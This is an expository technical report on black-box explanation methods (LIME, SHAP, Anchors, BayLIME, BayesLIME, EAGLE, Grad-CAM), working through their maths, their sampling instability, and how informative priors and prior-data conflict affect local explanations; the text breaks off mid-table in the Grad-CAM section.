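# Sources of prior knowledge for explaining black-box models

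## How methods explain one prediction by sampling, and why the answers vary

A machine-learning model takes an input made up of features, such as the words of a message or the columns of a patient's record, and returns a prediction. Many of the most accurate models use so many internal steps that nobody can read off the reasons for a prediction. Explainable AI is the field that tries to recover those reasons. An *explainer* is a method for explaining a model's prediction. A *local explanation* covers one prediction and holds at most for inputs near the original. It is usually an *attribution*, a list of numbers showing how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

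Some explainers use information from inside the model. Grad-CAM, a method for image-recognition networks, traces gradients (how strongly the output responds to small changes in the network's internal values) back to the last convolutional layer and turns them into a heat map over the picture. It requires access to the network's internals and works only on certain types of network. Other explainers treat the model as a *black box*, which means they run it on chosen inputs and use only the outputs. Each run on one input is a *query*. Because querying needs only inputs and outputs, a hospital can apply the same procedure to a random forest and a neural network that both predict which emergency patients will deteriorate (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable AI in healthcare*).

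The two best-known black-box explainers are LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017). *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counted 21,343 papers citing LIME by January 2025. In medicine, SHAP is now more common. Of the 36 healthcare studies that Aravindkumar and colleagues reviewed, 21 used SHAP and about 11 used LIME. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review from August 2026, suggests that LIME's instability may be part of the reason. *XALIGN* (2026) describes both methods as unstable and open to manipulation, but still counts attribution among the most widely adopted kinds of explanation.

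### LIME, step by step

In the textbook chapter *LIME*, Christoph Molnar applies Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) to a spam filter that gives the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 0.99 probability of being spam. LIME first makes *perturbed samples*, which are varied copies of the input. For text, it deletes words at random and represents each copy as a row of ones (word kept) and zeros (word removed). It then runs the filter on every copy and records the output.

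| Copy sent to the filter | Words kept, out of 7 (smiley included) | Weight | Spam probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 6 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| For visit my channel! ;) | 5 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 5 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| For Song visit ;) | 4 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Christmas Song visit ;) | 4 | 0.57 | 0.17 |

Copies close to the original should count for more, so LIME gives each one a weight. In the table the weight is just the share of words kept. The standard version uses an exponential *kernel*, a function that turns distance into weight:

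$$\pi(z') = \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z'$ is the row of ones and zeros, $D$ is its distance from the original (a row of all ones), and $\sigma$ is the *kernel width*. With straight-line distance, $D^2$ is the number of hidden features. At $\sigma = 1$, a copy with one feature hidden gets weight 0.37 and a copy with three hidden gets 0.05.

LIME then fits a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the black box near this one input. The usual choice is a linear model $g$, with one coefficient per feature. LIME picks the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error

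$$\sum_{z'} \pi(z')\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the black box's output on the copy. By default LIME's Python code also adds a small penalty $r$ on large coefficients. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, write the solution in one line:

$$\beta = (X^T W X + rI)^{-1} X^T W y$$

The rows of $X$ are the copies, $W$ holds their weights, $y$ holds the model's outputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. The coefficients $\beta$ are the explanation. For the spam comment, "channel!" has a coefficient of 6.18, while "visit" and the smiley have coefficients of zero. This pattern is already visible in the table, where the probability is 0.99 for every copy that keeps "channel!" and 0.17 for every copy that drops it.

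For images, LIME uses superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) as features and hides one by painting it grey. For tables, it draws new values for each column from a normal distribution with that column's mean and spread. Molnar objects to the table method because the samples centre on the training data instead of the input being explained, and because they ignore correlations between columns, so LIME may fit its explanation to very unlikely rows.

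The procedure can reveal things that accuracy scores miss. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, explains a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

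They also acknowledged two limits. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear surrogate with good *fidelity*, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model does. Some behaviour also can't be expressed in the chosen features. For example, no set of superpixels can explain a model that labels every sepia-toned photo "retro".

### Shapley values

LIME's kernel and penalty are choices of convenience. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starting instead from conditions that an attribution should meet. The numbers should add up to the prediction. A missing feature should get zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same regardless of the other features, its number should not fall. The only additive attribution that meets all three conditions is the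 Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players.

The features are the players. Write $v(S)$ for the model's average output when the features in the set $S$ keep their actual values and the rest vary. With $d$ features in all, collected in the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

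Feature $i$'s contribution is the change in the average output when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

A small model from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, makes this concrete. It has two features, each 0 or 1. Whenever feature 1 is 1, the output is 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is 3/2 if feature 2 is 1 and −1/2 if feature 2 is 0. The input to explain is (1, 1), with prediction 1. If all four inputs are equally likely, the averages are $v(\emptyset) = 3/4$, $v(\{1\}) = 1$, $v(\{2\}) = 5/4$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. There are two orders of arrival, so each counts for half:

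$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac34\right) + \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac54\right) = 0$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac54 - \tfrac34\right) + \tfrac12\left(1 - 1\right) = \tfrac14$$

The two values sum to 1/4, which is exactly the gap between the prediction and the overall average.

The arithmetic is right, but the result is strange. As long as feature 1 stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2. In logic-based methods, this makes the value of feature 1 a *sufficient explanation*, a set of feature values that determines the prediction regardless of the others. Yet all the credit goes to feature 2. Létoffé and colleagues attribute this to the choice of $v$ and propose a different one. Reading a Shapley value as "how much the prediction depends on this feature" is misleading here, and extra queries cannot help because the values above are already exact.

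Exactness is a luxury in any case. Each feature is either in $S$ or out of it, so the formula runs over $2^d$ sets: 1,024 for ten features, more than a billion for thirty. Each $v(S)$ is itself an average that may take many queries. Practical tools therefore estimate. One way is to draw a small random sample of orders and average over those. Another is Kernel SHAP, for which Lundberg and Lee proved that a LIME-style weighted regression recovers the Shapley values if it uses the right kernel:

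$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features kept. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three gets weight 1/4 and a copy that keeps two gets 1/8. So nearly empty copies count as much as nearly complete ones, quite unlike LIME, and there is no width to set. The regression also makes better use of its queries. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports much more accurate estimates from it than from sampled orders, on two decision trees, one of which used only 3 of its 100 features.

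### Anchors

An explanation can also be a rule. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as a set of conditions that holds for the input and keeps the prediction the same in at least a chosen share of samples, 95% in the paper's examples, when the other features are perturbed. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad". While both are present, the model almost always predicts a positive review. A LIME explanation of the same sentence gives "not" a positive coefficient, which could lead a reader to expect that "not" helps in other sentences too, but in "not good" it does the opposite. The anchor applies only where all its conditions hold. It is a looser, statistical version of the sufficient explanation, and finding one still takes many queries because the explainer has to estimate from samples how often each candidate rule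 holds.

### Why two runs disagree

All of these methods draw samples at random, and a different draw can give a different answer. Suppose an explainer can sample only one order of arrival for the two-feature model. If feature 1 comes first, the estimates are 1/4 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. If feature 2 comes first, they are −1/4 and 1/2. The true values are 0 and 1/4, so both estimates are wrong in either case, and the sign of feature 1's estimate depends on which order was drawn.

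The same problem occurs on a larger scale with real image models. Zhao and colleagues took a photo that Inception V3, a standard image-recognition network, classified as a Bernese mountain dog, and used LIME to identify the superpixels responsible. Computing time grew linearly with the number of perturbed samples, and a 20-second limit allowed about 100 samples on their machine. Three runs under that limit, on the same photo and network, gave noticeably different sets of top four superpixels.

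Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be fairly robust to sampling noise because its kernel gives distant samples less weight. That expectation fails when there are few samples. Zhao and colleagues repeated explanations of house-price predictions 200 times and measured how well the feature rankings matched. This agreement between repeated explanations of one prediction, called *consistency*, was very low below about 200 samples and rose quickly as the number of samples grew.

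Taking more samples reduces the variation, but it also takes longer, because nearly all the computing time goes to querying the model. Running a large network hundreds of times takes much longer than fitting a linear surrogate. On 2016 hardware, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees from 5,000 samples, but around ten minutes to explain one prediction by an Inception network. Random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many queries. Fixing the random seed would make every run identical, but the result would still depend on one arbitrary draw.

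The kernel width causes a separate problem that more samples do not fix. If a model's output rises with a feature near the input but falls over a wider range, a narrow kernel gives that feature a positive coefficient and a wide kernel gives it a negative one. Neither is a sampling error. In Molnar's single-feature example, changing the width leaves it unclear whether the feature's effect is positive, negative or zero. LIME's code for tabular data sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Molnar asks where the 0.75 comes from, finds no good method for choosing a width, and calls this LIME's biggest problem.

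Narrowing the kernel to stay local also wastes queries. At $\sigma = 1$, a copy with five hidden features has a weight below 0.01, so a hundred samples may give the surrogate only as much information as a handful of fully weighted ones. At $\sigma = 3$, the same copy has a weight of 0.57, but the surrogate then describes behaviour much further from the input.

Switching explainers also involves choosing how to represent an absent feature. An explainer can replace the feature's value with values drawn without regard to the remaining features, or only with values that are plausible given those features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction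 was below 0.5.

Unreliable explanations do more harm when people trust them. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, using eight versions of the Shapley value. No version made the reviewers more accurate, but the explanations did make them more confident.

### Getting more from the same queries

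Much of the research since 2016 has gone into repairing the procedure. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, list fourteen variants of LIME, most of which change how it samples or what surrogate it fits. One variant, DLIME, replaces random sampling with a deterministic scheme, but they warn that it may miss subtle patterns in the model. Consistency alone doesn't make an explanation faithful to the model, since an explainer that returned the same list for every model and prediction would be perfectly consistent.

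A user with a fixed number of queries wants an explanation that is both more consistent and more faithful. An explainer that starts with sound knowledge about the model might need fewer samples than one that relies on samples alone. Zhao and colleagues built a Bayesian version of LIME on this idea and tried three sources of outside knowledge. The first is another explainer, preferably one that works on a different principle, such as Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients. The second is a verification or testing tool, such as a detector that reconstructs the hidden trigger an attacker has planted in a model. The third is the explanations already computed for similar inputs, whose average gives a first guess for the next one.

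## How a prior changes a local explanation

LIME's penalty on large coefficients pulls every coefficient towards zero, most strongly when samples are few. BayLIME, the Bayesian version, pulls the coefficients towards an attribution that someone already has reason to expect, called the *prior mean*. The *prior precision* sets the strength of the pull. Together, the mean and precision make up the *prior*, which is what one assumes about an explanation before making new queries.

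### The update

BayLIME keeps LIME's perturbed samples, kernel and linear surrogate. Zhao and colleagues add the assumption that the black box's output on each sample equals the surrogate's value plus normally distributed noise with precision $\alpha$ (one divided by the variance). A sample's kernel weight $\pi_i$ multiplies that precision, so a distant sample counts as a noisier measurement. They also assume that the coefficients $\beta$ follow a normal distribution around the prior mean $\mu_0$, with the same precision $\lambda$ for every feature.

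Bayes' rule multiplies the two probability densities. The most probable coefficients are then the ones that minimise

$$\alpha \sum_i \pi_i\,(y_i - x_i\beta)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \beta - \mu_0 \rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is the row of feature values for copy $i$ and $y_i$ is the model's output on it. The left-hand term is LIME's weighted squared error, and the right-hand term is a penalty for straying from the prior mean. Setting the derivative to zero gives

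$$\mu_n = (\lambda I + \alpha X^T W X)^{-1}\,(\lambda \mu_0 + \alpha X^T W y)$$

This is the *posterior mean*, which BayLIME returns as its explanation. Setting $\mu_0 = 0$ and $\lambda/\alpha = r$ gives LIME's own formula, so ordinary LIME already has a prior centred on zero. The coefficients depend on $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ only through their ratio, so doubling both doesn't change the coefficients but makes the result look more certain.

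Now write $b$ for the sampled estimate, the coefficients that the weighted samples alone would give. Since $X^T W y = X^T W X\,b$, the update becomes

$$\mu_n = (\lambda I + \alpha X^T W X)^{-1}\,(\lambda\,\mu_0 + \alpha X^T W X\, b)$$

which is a weighted sum of the prior mean and the sampled estimate. With a single feature and the same kernel weight $c$ for every sample, the matrices shrink to ordinary numbers:

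$$\mu_n = w\,\mu_0 + (1-w)\,b, \qquad w = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha c n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples and $w$ is the *prior weight*, the share of the final explanation that comes from the prior. Zhao and colleagues interpret $\lambda$ as a count of imaginary earlier samples. The new queries contribute $\alpha c n$ effective samples, and the prior and the new queries are each weighted in proportion to their counts.

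This version of $w$ holds for numerical columns. LIME samples them from a standard normal distribution, so each column's squared values add up to about $n$. A superpixel is shown or hidden with equal chance, so its squared values add up to only about $n/2$. The same $\lambda$ therefore has about twice as much weight relative to the samples for an image as for a table.

With several features, the prior influences some combinations of features more than others. For example, if two superpixels happen to be hidden together in every sample, the samples may show that their combined effect is 0.4, but they contain no information on how to divide it. With a prior mean of 0.6 for one superpixel and 0 for the other, $\lambda = 20$, and 50 effective samples, the update moves the total to 0.43, close to the sampled value. The difference between the two stays at the prior's 0.6, so the coefficients are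 0.52 and −0.08. Such an exact coincidence is unlikely in a long run of random samples. But whenever there are fewer samples than features, the samples contain no information about some combination of features, and the explanation repeats the prior for that combination.

### A worked example

Take one feature with $\lambda = 20$, $\alpha = 1$ and $c = 0.5$. The prior mean is 0.6 and the sampled estimate is 0.2. With 100 samples, $\alpha c n = 50$, so

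$$w = \frac{20}{20 + 50} = 0.286, \qquad \mu_n = 0.286 \times 0.6 + 0.714 \times 0.2 = 0.314$$

With 1,000 samples, the prior weight falls to 0.038 and the result to 0.215. In the table, the sampled estimate is fixed at 0.2. The table also shows the standard deviation of the result across runs, with and without the prior.

| Samples | Prior weight | Blended result | Variation, samples alone | Variation, blended |
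|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.520 | 0.447 | 0.089 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.224 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 0.286 | 0.314 | 0.141 | 0.101 |
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.215 | 0.045 | 0.043 |

Blending reduces the variation at every sample size because the prior mean is the same in every run. But the last column rises and then falls as the sample size grows. The runs agree at 10 samples because they mostly repeat the prior, and at 1,000 because there are enough samples to give similar estimates in each run. They agree least in between, where the prior and the samples have equal weight. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar dip in some of their consistency curves.

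The kernel width affects the prior's weight through $c$. If a narrower kernel cut $c$ from 0.5 to 0.05, 100 samples would count as only 5, the prior weight would rise to 0.8 and the result would move from 0.314 to 0.52. BayLIME's explanations are less sensitive to kernel width than LIME's because the prior mean doesn't depend on the kernel, but this doesn't settle which width is right.

### Three settings

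BayLIME can run with different amounts of outside knowledge:

| Setting | Prior mean $\mu_0$ | Prior precision $\lambda$ | Noise precision $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | zero | estimated from the samples | estimated from the samples |
| Partial prior | supplied | supplied | estimated from the samples |
| Full prior | supplied | supplied | supplied |

BayLIME estimates a missing value by starting from a guess and updating it until it stops changing. Zhao and colleagues could not tell the consistency of BayLIME without a prior apart from that of LIME. Any gain in consistency therefore comes from the knowledge supplied, not from the switch to Bayesian regression itself.

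The full setting requires a value for the noise, which is how badly a straight line fits the model near this input. People rarely know this value in advance. The partial setting is more practical, but it amplifies the effect of a wrong prior mean. The wrong mean pulls the surrogate away from the samples, and the estimation step counts the resulting misfit as noise and lowers $\alpha$, which gives the prior more weight. With one feature and 100 samples, this amplification is tiny. It can matter when there are nearly as many features as samples, because then there is little other evidence about the noise.

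### How wrong can a prior be?

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list bias from incorrect priors as BayLIME's main limitation. Zhao and colleagues accept that this can happen but do not work out how large an error in the prior it takes. The calculation below is original to this report and applies the textbook definition of mean squared error to Zhao and colleagues' one-feature formula.

Suppose that the prior mean misses the true coefficient by $d$, and that the sampled estimate is right on average with variance $s^2$. The blend then has a mean squared error of

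$$w^2 d^2 + (1-w)^2 s^2$$

Using the samples alone gives $s^2$. The blend is better only when

$$d^2 < s^2\,\frac{2-w}{w}$$

In the worked example, $s^2 = 1/(\alpha c n) = 0.02$. The right-hand side is 0.12, so blending helps as long as the prior mean is off by less than about 0.35. If the true value is 0.2, a prior mean of 0.6 is off by 0.4, and blending raises the mean squared error slightly, from 0.020 to 0.023.

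The same prior would have helped with fewer samples. Substituting the formula for $w$ turns the condition into

$$d^2 < s^2 + \frac{2}{\lambda}$$

With only 10 samples, $s^2$ is 0.2 and the limit on $d$ rises to 0.55. A prior that is off by 0.4 then cuts the mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.11. This prior reduces the error only when there are fewer than about 33 samples, so a mediocre prior can be worth using when queries are scarce. With more samples it increases the error, although the increase shrinks to about 4% by 1,000 samples.

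Nobody knows the true coefficient, so a user can't check the condition directly. What the user can see is the gap between the prior mean and the sampled estimate. A simple test divides that gap by its standard error, the typical size it would have if the prior were as accurate as its precision implies:

$$\frac{|\mu_0 - b|}{\sqrt{1/\lambda + s^2}} = \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{0.05 + 0.02}} \approx 1.5$$

The usual threshold is 1.96, so this harmful prior passes the test. The sampled estimate varies between runs, and the gap will sometimes be larger, but the test would flag this prior in only about one run in five.

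A test with a threshold of 1.96 will accept some harmful priors, however many samples are taken. In units of the same standard error, blending starts to do harm when the prior is off by $\sqrt{2-w}$, which always lies between 1 and 1.41. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these priors, but it would also reject many good ones whose samples happened to land far away.

### "Consistently and robustly bad"

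Zhao and colleagues raise the objection that BayLIME may give a "consistently and robustly bad" explanation if the prior is bad, so it seems useful only to someone who already knows that the prior is good. They reply that nobody ever knows this for certain, and that a prior is evidence, which it is unwise to discard without a sound reason. If there is proof that a prior (or a set of samples) is untrustworthy, the user should leave it out. They treat finding trustworthy priors as a separate engineering problem, and they consider it cheating to choose a prior because the resulting explanation looks good to people.

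The reply is a sound defence of using imperfect priors, and the calculation above supports it. Suppose that $\lambda$ is well calibrated, so that the squared error of the prior mean averages $1/\lambda$ across many explanations. This is always below the threshold of $s^2 + 2/\lambda$, so blending helps on average. Blending can help even if the prior is somewhat overconfident. In the worked example, a precision of 20 implies a typical error of 0.22, and the prior's actual errors could be about one and a half times as large before blending did more harm than good.

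But the defence depends on $\lambda$ roughly reflecting how reliable the prior is, and calling the prior evidence does not ensure that. Counting imaginary samples measures how much material went into a prior, but gives little indication of whether that material describes the model. An explainer with a systematic fault can draw on thousands of internal values and still be wrong about the same feature every time.

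A bad prior also removes a warning sign. When LIME has too few samples, its runs disagree, and a careful user can see that something is wrong. With a large enough $\lambda$, every run returns the prior mean, so the runs agree perfectly whatever the model does. The sampled estimate $b$ comes from the same queries as the blend, so when there are enough samples to calculate it, a tool can show both without extra queries. The user can then see how much of the explanation came from the prior.

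### What statistics offers

Statisticians call a clash between the prior and the data *prior-data conflict*. Walter and Augustin (2009) showed in *Bayesian Linear Regression* that the standard Bayesian models react to it weakly or not at all, although one might expect them to become less certain.

When the noise is known, as in BayLIME's full setting, disagreement between the prior and the samples does not widen the posterior. In the one-feature case, the posterior precision is $\lambda + \alpha c n$, which includes neither the prior mean nor the sampled estimate. If the prior mean in the worked example is changed from 0.6 to an absurd 6, the posterior mean becomes 1.86, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.09. That interval excludes the prior mean and is far from the sampled estimate, yet it is as narrow as it would be if the two had agreed.

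When the noise is unknown, Walter and Augustin found that conflict between the prior and the data can widen the intervals, because the noise estimate includes a term for the distance between them. But that term carries little weight. With one feature, 100 samples and a weak prior on the noise, its weight is about 1 in 100, so a gap of 0.4 raises the noise estimate by just over 1%. With several features, the widening also applies equally to all of them. If the prior is badly wrong about one superpixel and right about nineteen, the user can't tell from the widening which one it got wrong.

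One remedy for conflict between the prior and the data is to use a set of priors. *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference* (2009) argues that a larger discrepancy between prior and sample should produce a less precise answer, and shows that earlier models built on sets of priors did not do this. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) explains that the fix is to vary the strength of the prior as well as its mean.

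The worked example shows why both the prior mean and $\lambda$ have to vary. With 100 samples and $\lambda$ fixed at 20, varying the prior mean from 0.5 to 0.7 gives results that span 0.06, whether the sampled estimate is 0.6 (agreement) or 0.2 (conflict). If $\lambda$ also varies from 5 to 40, the results run from 0.56 to 0.64 under agreement and from 0.23 to 0.42 under conflict, which is more than twice as wide. An explainer could report that range for each feature, using the same queries for every prior in the set, but a user who wanted one number would get two.

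Another approach comes from medical statistics, where the prior often summarises earlier trials and the worry is that the new patients are different. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) describes a mixture of an informed prior and a weak one. Before the data arrive, the informed part has a probability $m$ of being the relevant one. Afterwards its probability becomes

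$$m' = \frac{m f_1}{m f_1 + (1-m) f_0}$$

where $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the densities that the informed and the weak part gave to the observed estimate. Under severe conflict $f_1$ collapses and the mixture falls back on the weak part, as *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) derives.

The same arithmetic applies to a LIME coefficient. In this example, $m$ starts at 0.5, the weak part is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate from 100 samples is still 0.2.

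| Prior mean | Gap, in standard errors | Probability left on the informed part | Result with the mixture | Result with the single prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 1.2 | 3.8 | 0.003 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The mixture practically eliminates the badly wrong prior but does much less about the mildly wrong one. The mildly wrong prior's probability goes up, because an estimate of 0.2 is still slightly more likely under that prior than under such a spread-out alternative.

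*On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) reports that if the weak part is extremely wide, the method may keep using the old information even when it is grossly inconsistent with the new. With a standard deviation of 1,000 instead of 1, the prior mean of 1.2 in the table would keep a probability of 0.75. A weak part that wide gives almost no density to any particular value, so even a terrible informed prior seems good by comparison.

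Some methods use a conflict test to set the mixture. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes one that adds just enough of the weak part to raise a prior predictive p-value to 0.05. This p-value is the probability, if the prior is right, of data at least as extreme as those observed. In the worked example it is already about 0.13, so the method would leave the harmful prior unchanged. *WOW* (2025) warns that adaptive weights of this general kind can still borrow too much from the prior when it conflicts with the data. It also describes an alternative, SAM, in which the user states how large a difference would matter in practice. For an explanation, that might be a difference large enough to change which feature ranks first.

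*bayprior* (2026), a software package for building and checking priors, supplements the p-value with a continuous measure of conflict that has no cut-off, because such checks typically lack the statistical power for a yes-or-no decision. A tool could apply the same idea to the calculation above by printing the gap in standard errors beside each coefficient and leaving the judgement to the reader. These methods are good at catching gross errors, but an error just large enough to do harm looks much like sampling noise, and no reweighting of the same hundred samples will reliably separate the two.

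### Keeping the prior at zero and choosing better queries

Other Bayesian explainers don't use an informed prior, which avoids the risk of using a wrong one. They set the prior mean to zero for every feature and are designed to get more information from each query.

Centring the prior at zero still affects the explanation. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) attributes much of LIME's instability to the zero-centred penalty combined with tiny kernel weights. With the paper's kernel width of 0.25 for images, 20 superpixels and straight-line distance, a copy with one superpixel hidden gets a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and a copy with half of them hidden gets about $10^{-70}$. Most random samples hide about half the superpixels, so they count for almost nothing, the penalty dominates, and the coefficients end up near zero. In one of the paper's examples, two runs with 16,384 samples each still produced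 very different sets of important superpixels.

The severity depends on the distance measure. With cosine distance, another common choice, the half-hidden copy would keep a weight of about 0.25. GLIME's remedy works with either measure. It draws copies near the original more often and weights all copies equally. This converges to the same explanation but needs far fewer samples.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, kept the zero-centred prior and used Bayesian inference to measure uncertainty. Their method has the confusingly similar name BayesLIME, and it has a SHAP counterpart called BayesSHAP. With the same kernel and penalty, BayesLIME's coefficients are identical to LIME's, but it adds a *credible interval* for each one, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. They checked 95% intervals from 100 samples against coefficients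 from 10,000 samples. Across two tabular datasets and eleven classes of images, the intervals contained the 10,000-sample value 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% of the time for BayesSHAP.

These intervals describe uncertainty about the best-fitting linear surrogate, so they can be narrow and accurate even where that surrogate describes the model badly. Slack and colleagues found that a strong prior made the intervals poorly calibrated.

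The intervals let a user decide in advance how many queries to pay for. After a small first batch of $S$ samples, the number still needed for an interval of width $W$ is

$$G = \frac{4 s_S^2}{\bar{\pi}\,(W/z)^2} - S$$

where $s_S^2$ is the weighted error of the surrogate on the first batch, $\bar{\pi}$ is the average kernel weight and $z$ depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). For pictures of the handwritten digit 4, the estimates ran from 200 to 5,000 samples at the loosest setting and up to 20,000 at stricter ones, so a fixed sample size is too small for some inputs and wasteful for others.

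Slack and colleagues also changed which altered copies of the input the explainer sends to the model. Their method, *focused sampling*, generates a pool of candidates and is more likely to choose those whose outputs the current surrogate predicts with the least certainty. On photographs of French bulldogs, the explanations stabilised within a couple of hundred queries, compared with more than 1,000 for random sampling.

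Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, point out a flaw in this rule. It ignores how far a candidate lies from the original, so it can spend queries on distant copies that the kernel then all but discards. Their method, EAGLE, picks the copy $z$ with the largest value of

$$\pi(z)\; z^T V z$$

where $V$ describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients and $\pi(z)$ is the kernel weight. Suppose that one candidate has an uncertainty $z^T V z$ of 0.5 and a kernel weight of 0.1, while another has 0.2 and 0.6. Focused sampling favours the former. EAGLE scores them 0.05 and 0.12 and picks the latter. Chugh and colleagues prove that, for a linear surrogate with normal noise, this choice gives the largest expected reduction in uncertainty from a single query.

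They tested it with 500 queries per explanation on 50 inputs from each of six datasets. The scores below measure how closely repeated runs agreed on the top five features, where 1 means every run produced the same five.

| Dataset | LIME | BayLIME | BayesLIME | GLIME | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.772 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.635 | 0.802 |
| German Credit | 0.645 | 0.678 | 0.631 | 0.546 | 0.775 |
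| Adult Income | 0.669 | 0.663 | 0.674 | 0.559 | 0.822 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.617 | 0.624 | 0.785 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.733 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.519 | 0.861 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.704 | 0.739 | 0.755 | 0.920 | 0.825 |

EAGLE has the best score on four of the six datasets. GLIME beats it on ImageNet, and Tilia, a variant that fits a small decision tree, beats it on COMPAS with 0.834. GLIME's scores on the others are surprisingly poor for a method designed to be more stable than LIME.

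BayLIME's scores stay within 0.04 of LIME's throughout. Chugh and colleagues describe no outside knowledge behind BayLIME's prior, and Zhao and colleagues' results would suggest near-identical scores without such knowledge. The table therefore provides little evidence of how EAGLE compares with a well-informed prior.

Consistency measures agreement between runs, not fidelity to the black-box model. EAGLE's consistency rose as Chugh and colleagues strengthened its zero-centred prior to ten times the default. At a hundred times the default, it fell on three of the four tabular datasets, when the coefficients became too small to tell apart. Some of the gain at moderate strength may have occurred because the runs shared a prior, as in the worked example.

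EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to reduce the surrogate's uncertainty as much as BayesLIME did with 500. On a separate score that combines the signs and ranks of the coefficients, it matched BayesLIME with 60 to 240 queries. Later queries add much less information. For 20 features, the theoretical limit on the total information gained rises only from 72 to 130 between 100 and 500 queries.

Choosing the queries also takes computing time. On COMPAS, an explanation from 500 queries took EAGLE 8.2 seconds, BayesLIME 14.6 and plain LIME 0.11. For a small random forest, it would be quicker to run LIME with many more samples. However, EAGLE's selection adds about 0.016 seconds per query, and the Inception network in Zhao and colleagues' example took about 0.2 seconds per query, so for a large network careful selection can easily save more time than it takes.

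The selection rule uses neither the model's outputs nor the prior mean, because in this kind of regression the remaining uncertainty depends only on the prior precision and on which copies the explainer has already chosen. An explainer could therefore combine the two approaches by starting from an informed prior and using this rule to pick its queries. If the prior were more precise for some features than for others, the rule would direct more queries to the features about which little was known.

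## Grad-CAM heat maps as a prior for LIME

Zhao and colleagues used a Grad-CAM heat map as one of the priors for BayLIME. Grad-CAM uses gradients instead of hiding patches of the image, so its mistakes may differ from LIME's.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

A convolutional network slides small filters over a picture. Each filter produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because its filters detect abstract patterns, such as parts of objects, and its feature maps still record where those patterns occur. The fully connected layers that often follow discard position.

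Grad-CAM runs the picture through the network once and takes the score $u$ for one class. It then calculates how strongly $u$ would respond to a small change in each cell of each feature map $A^k$. Averaging these gradients over the $Z$ cells of a map gives that map's weight:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial u}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The weight is a straight-line (Taylor) approximation of everything the network does after that layer. Grad-CAM adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU:

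$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k g_k A^k\Bigr)$$

Suppose that a layer has only two feature maps of four cells each, with weights 0.5 and −0.4.

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
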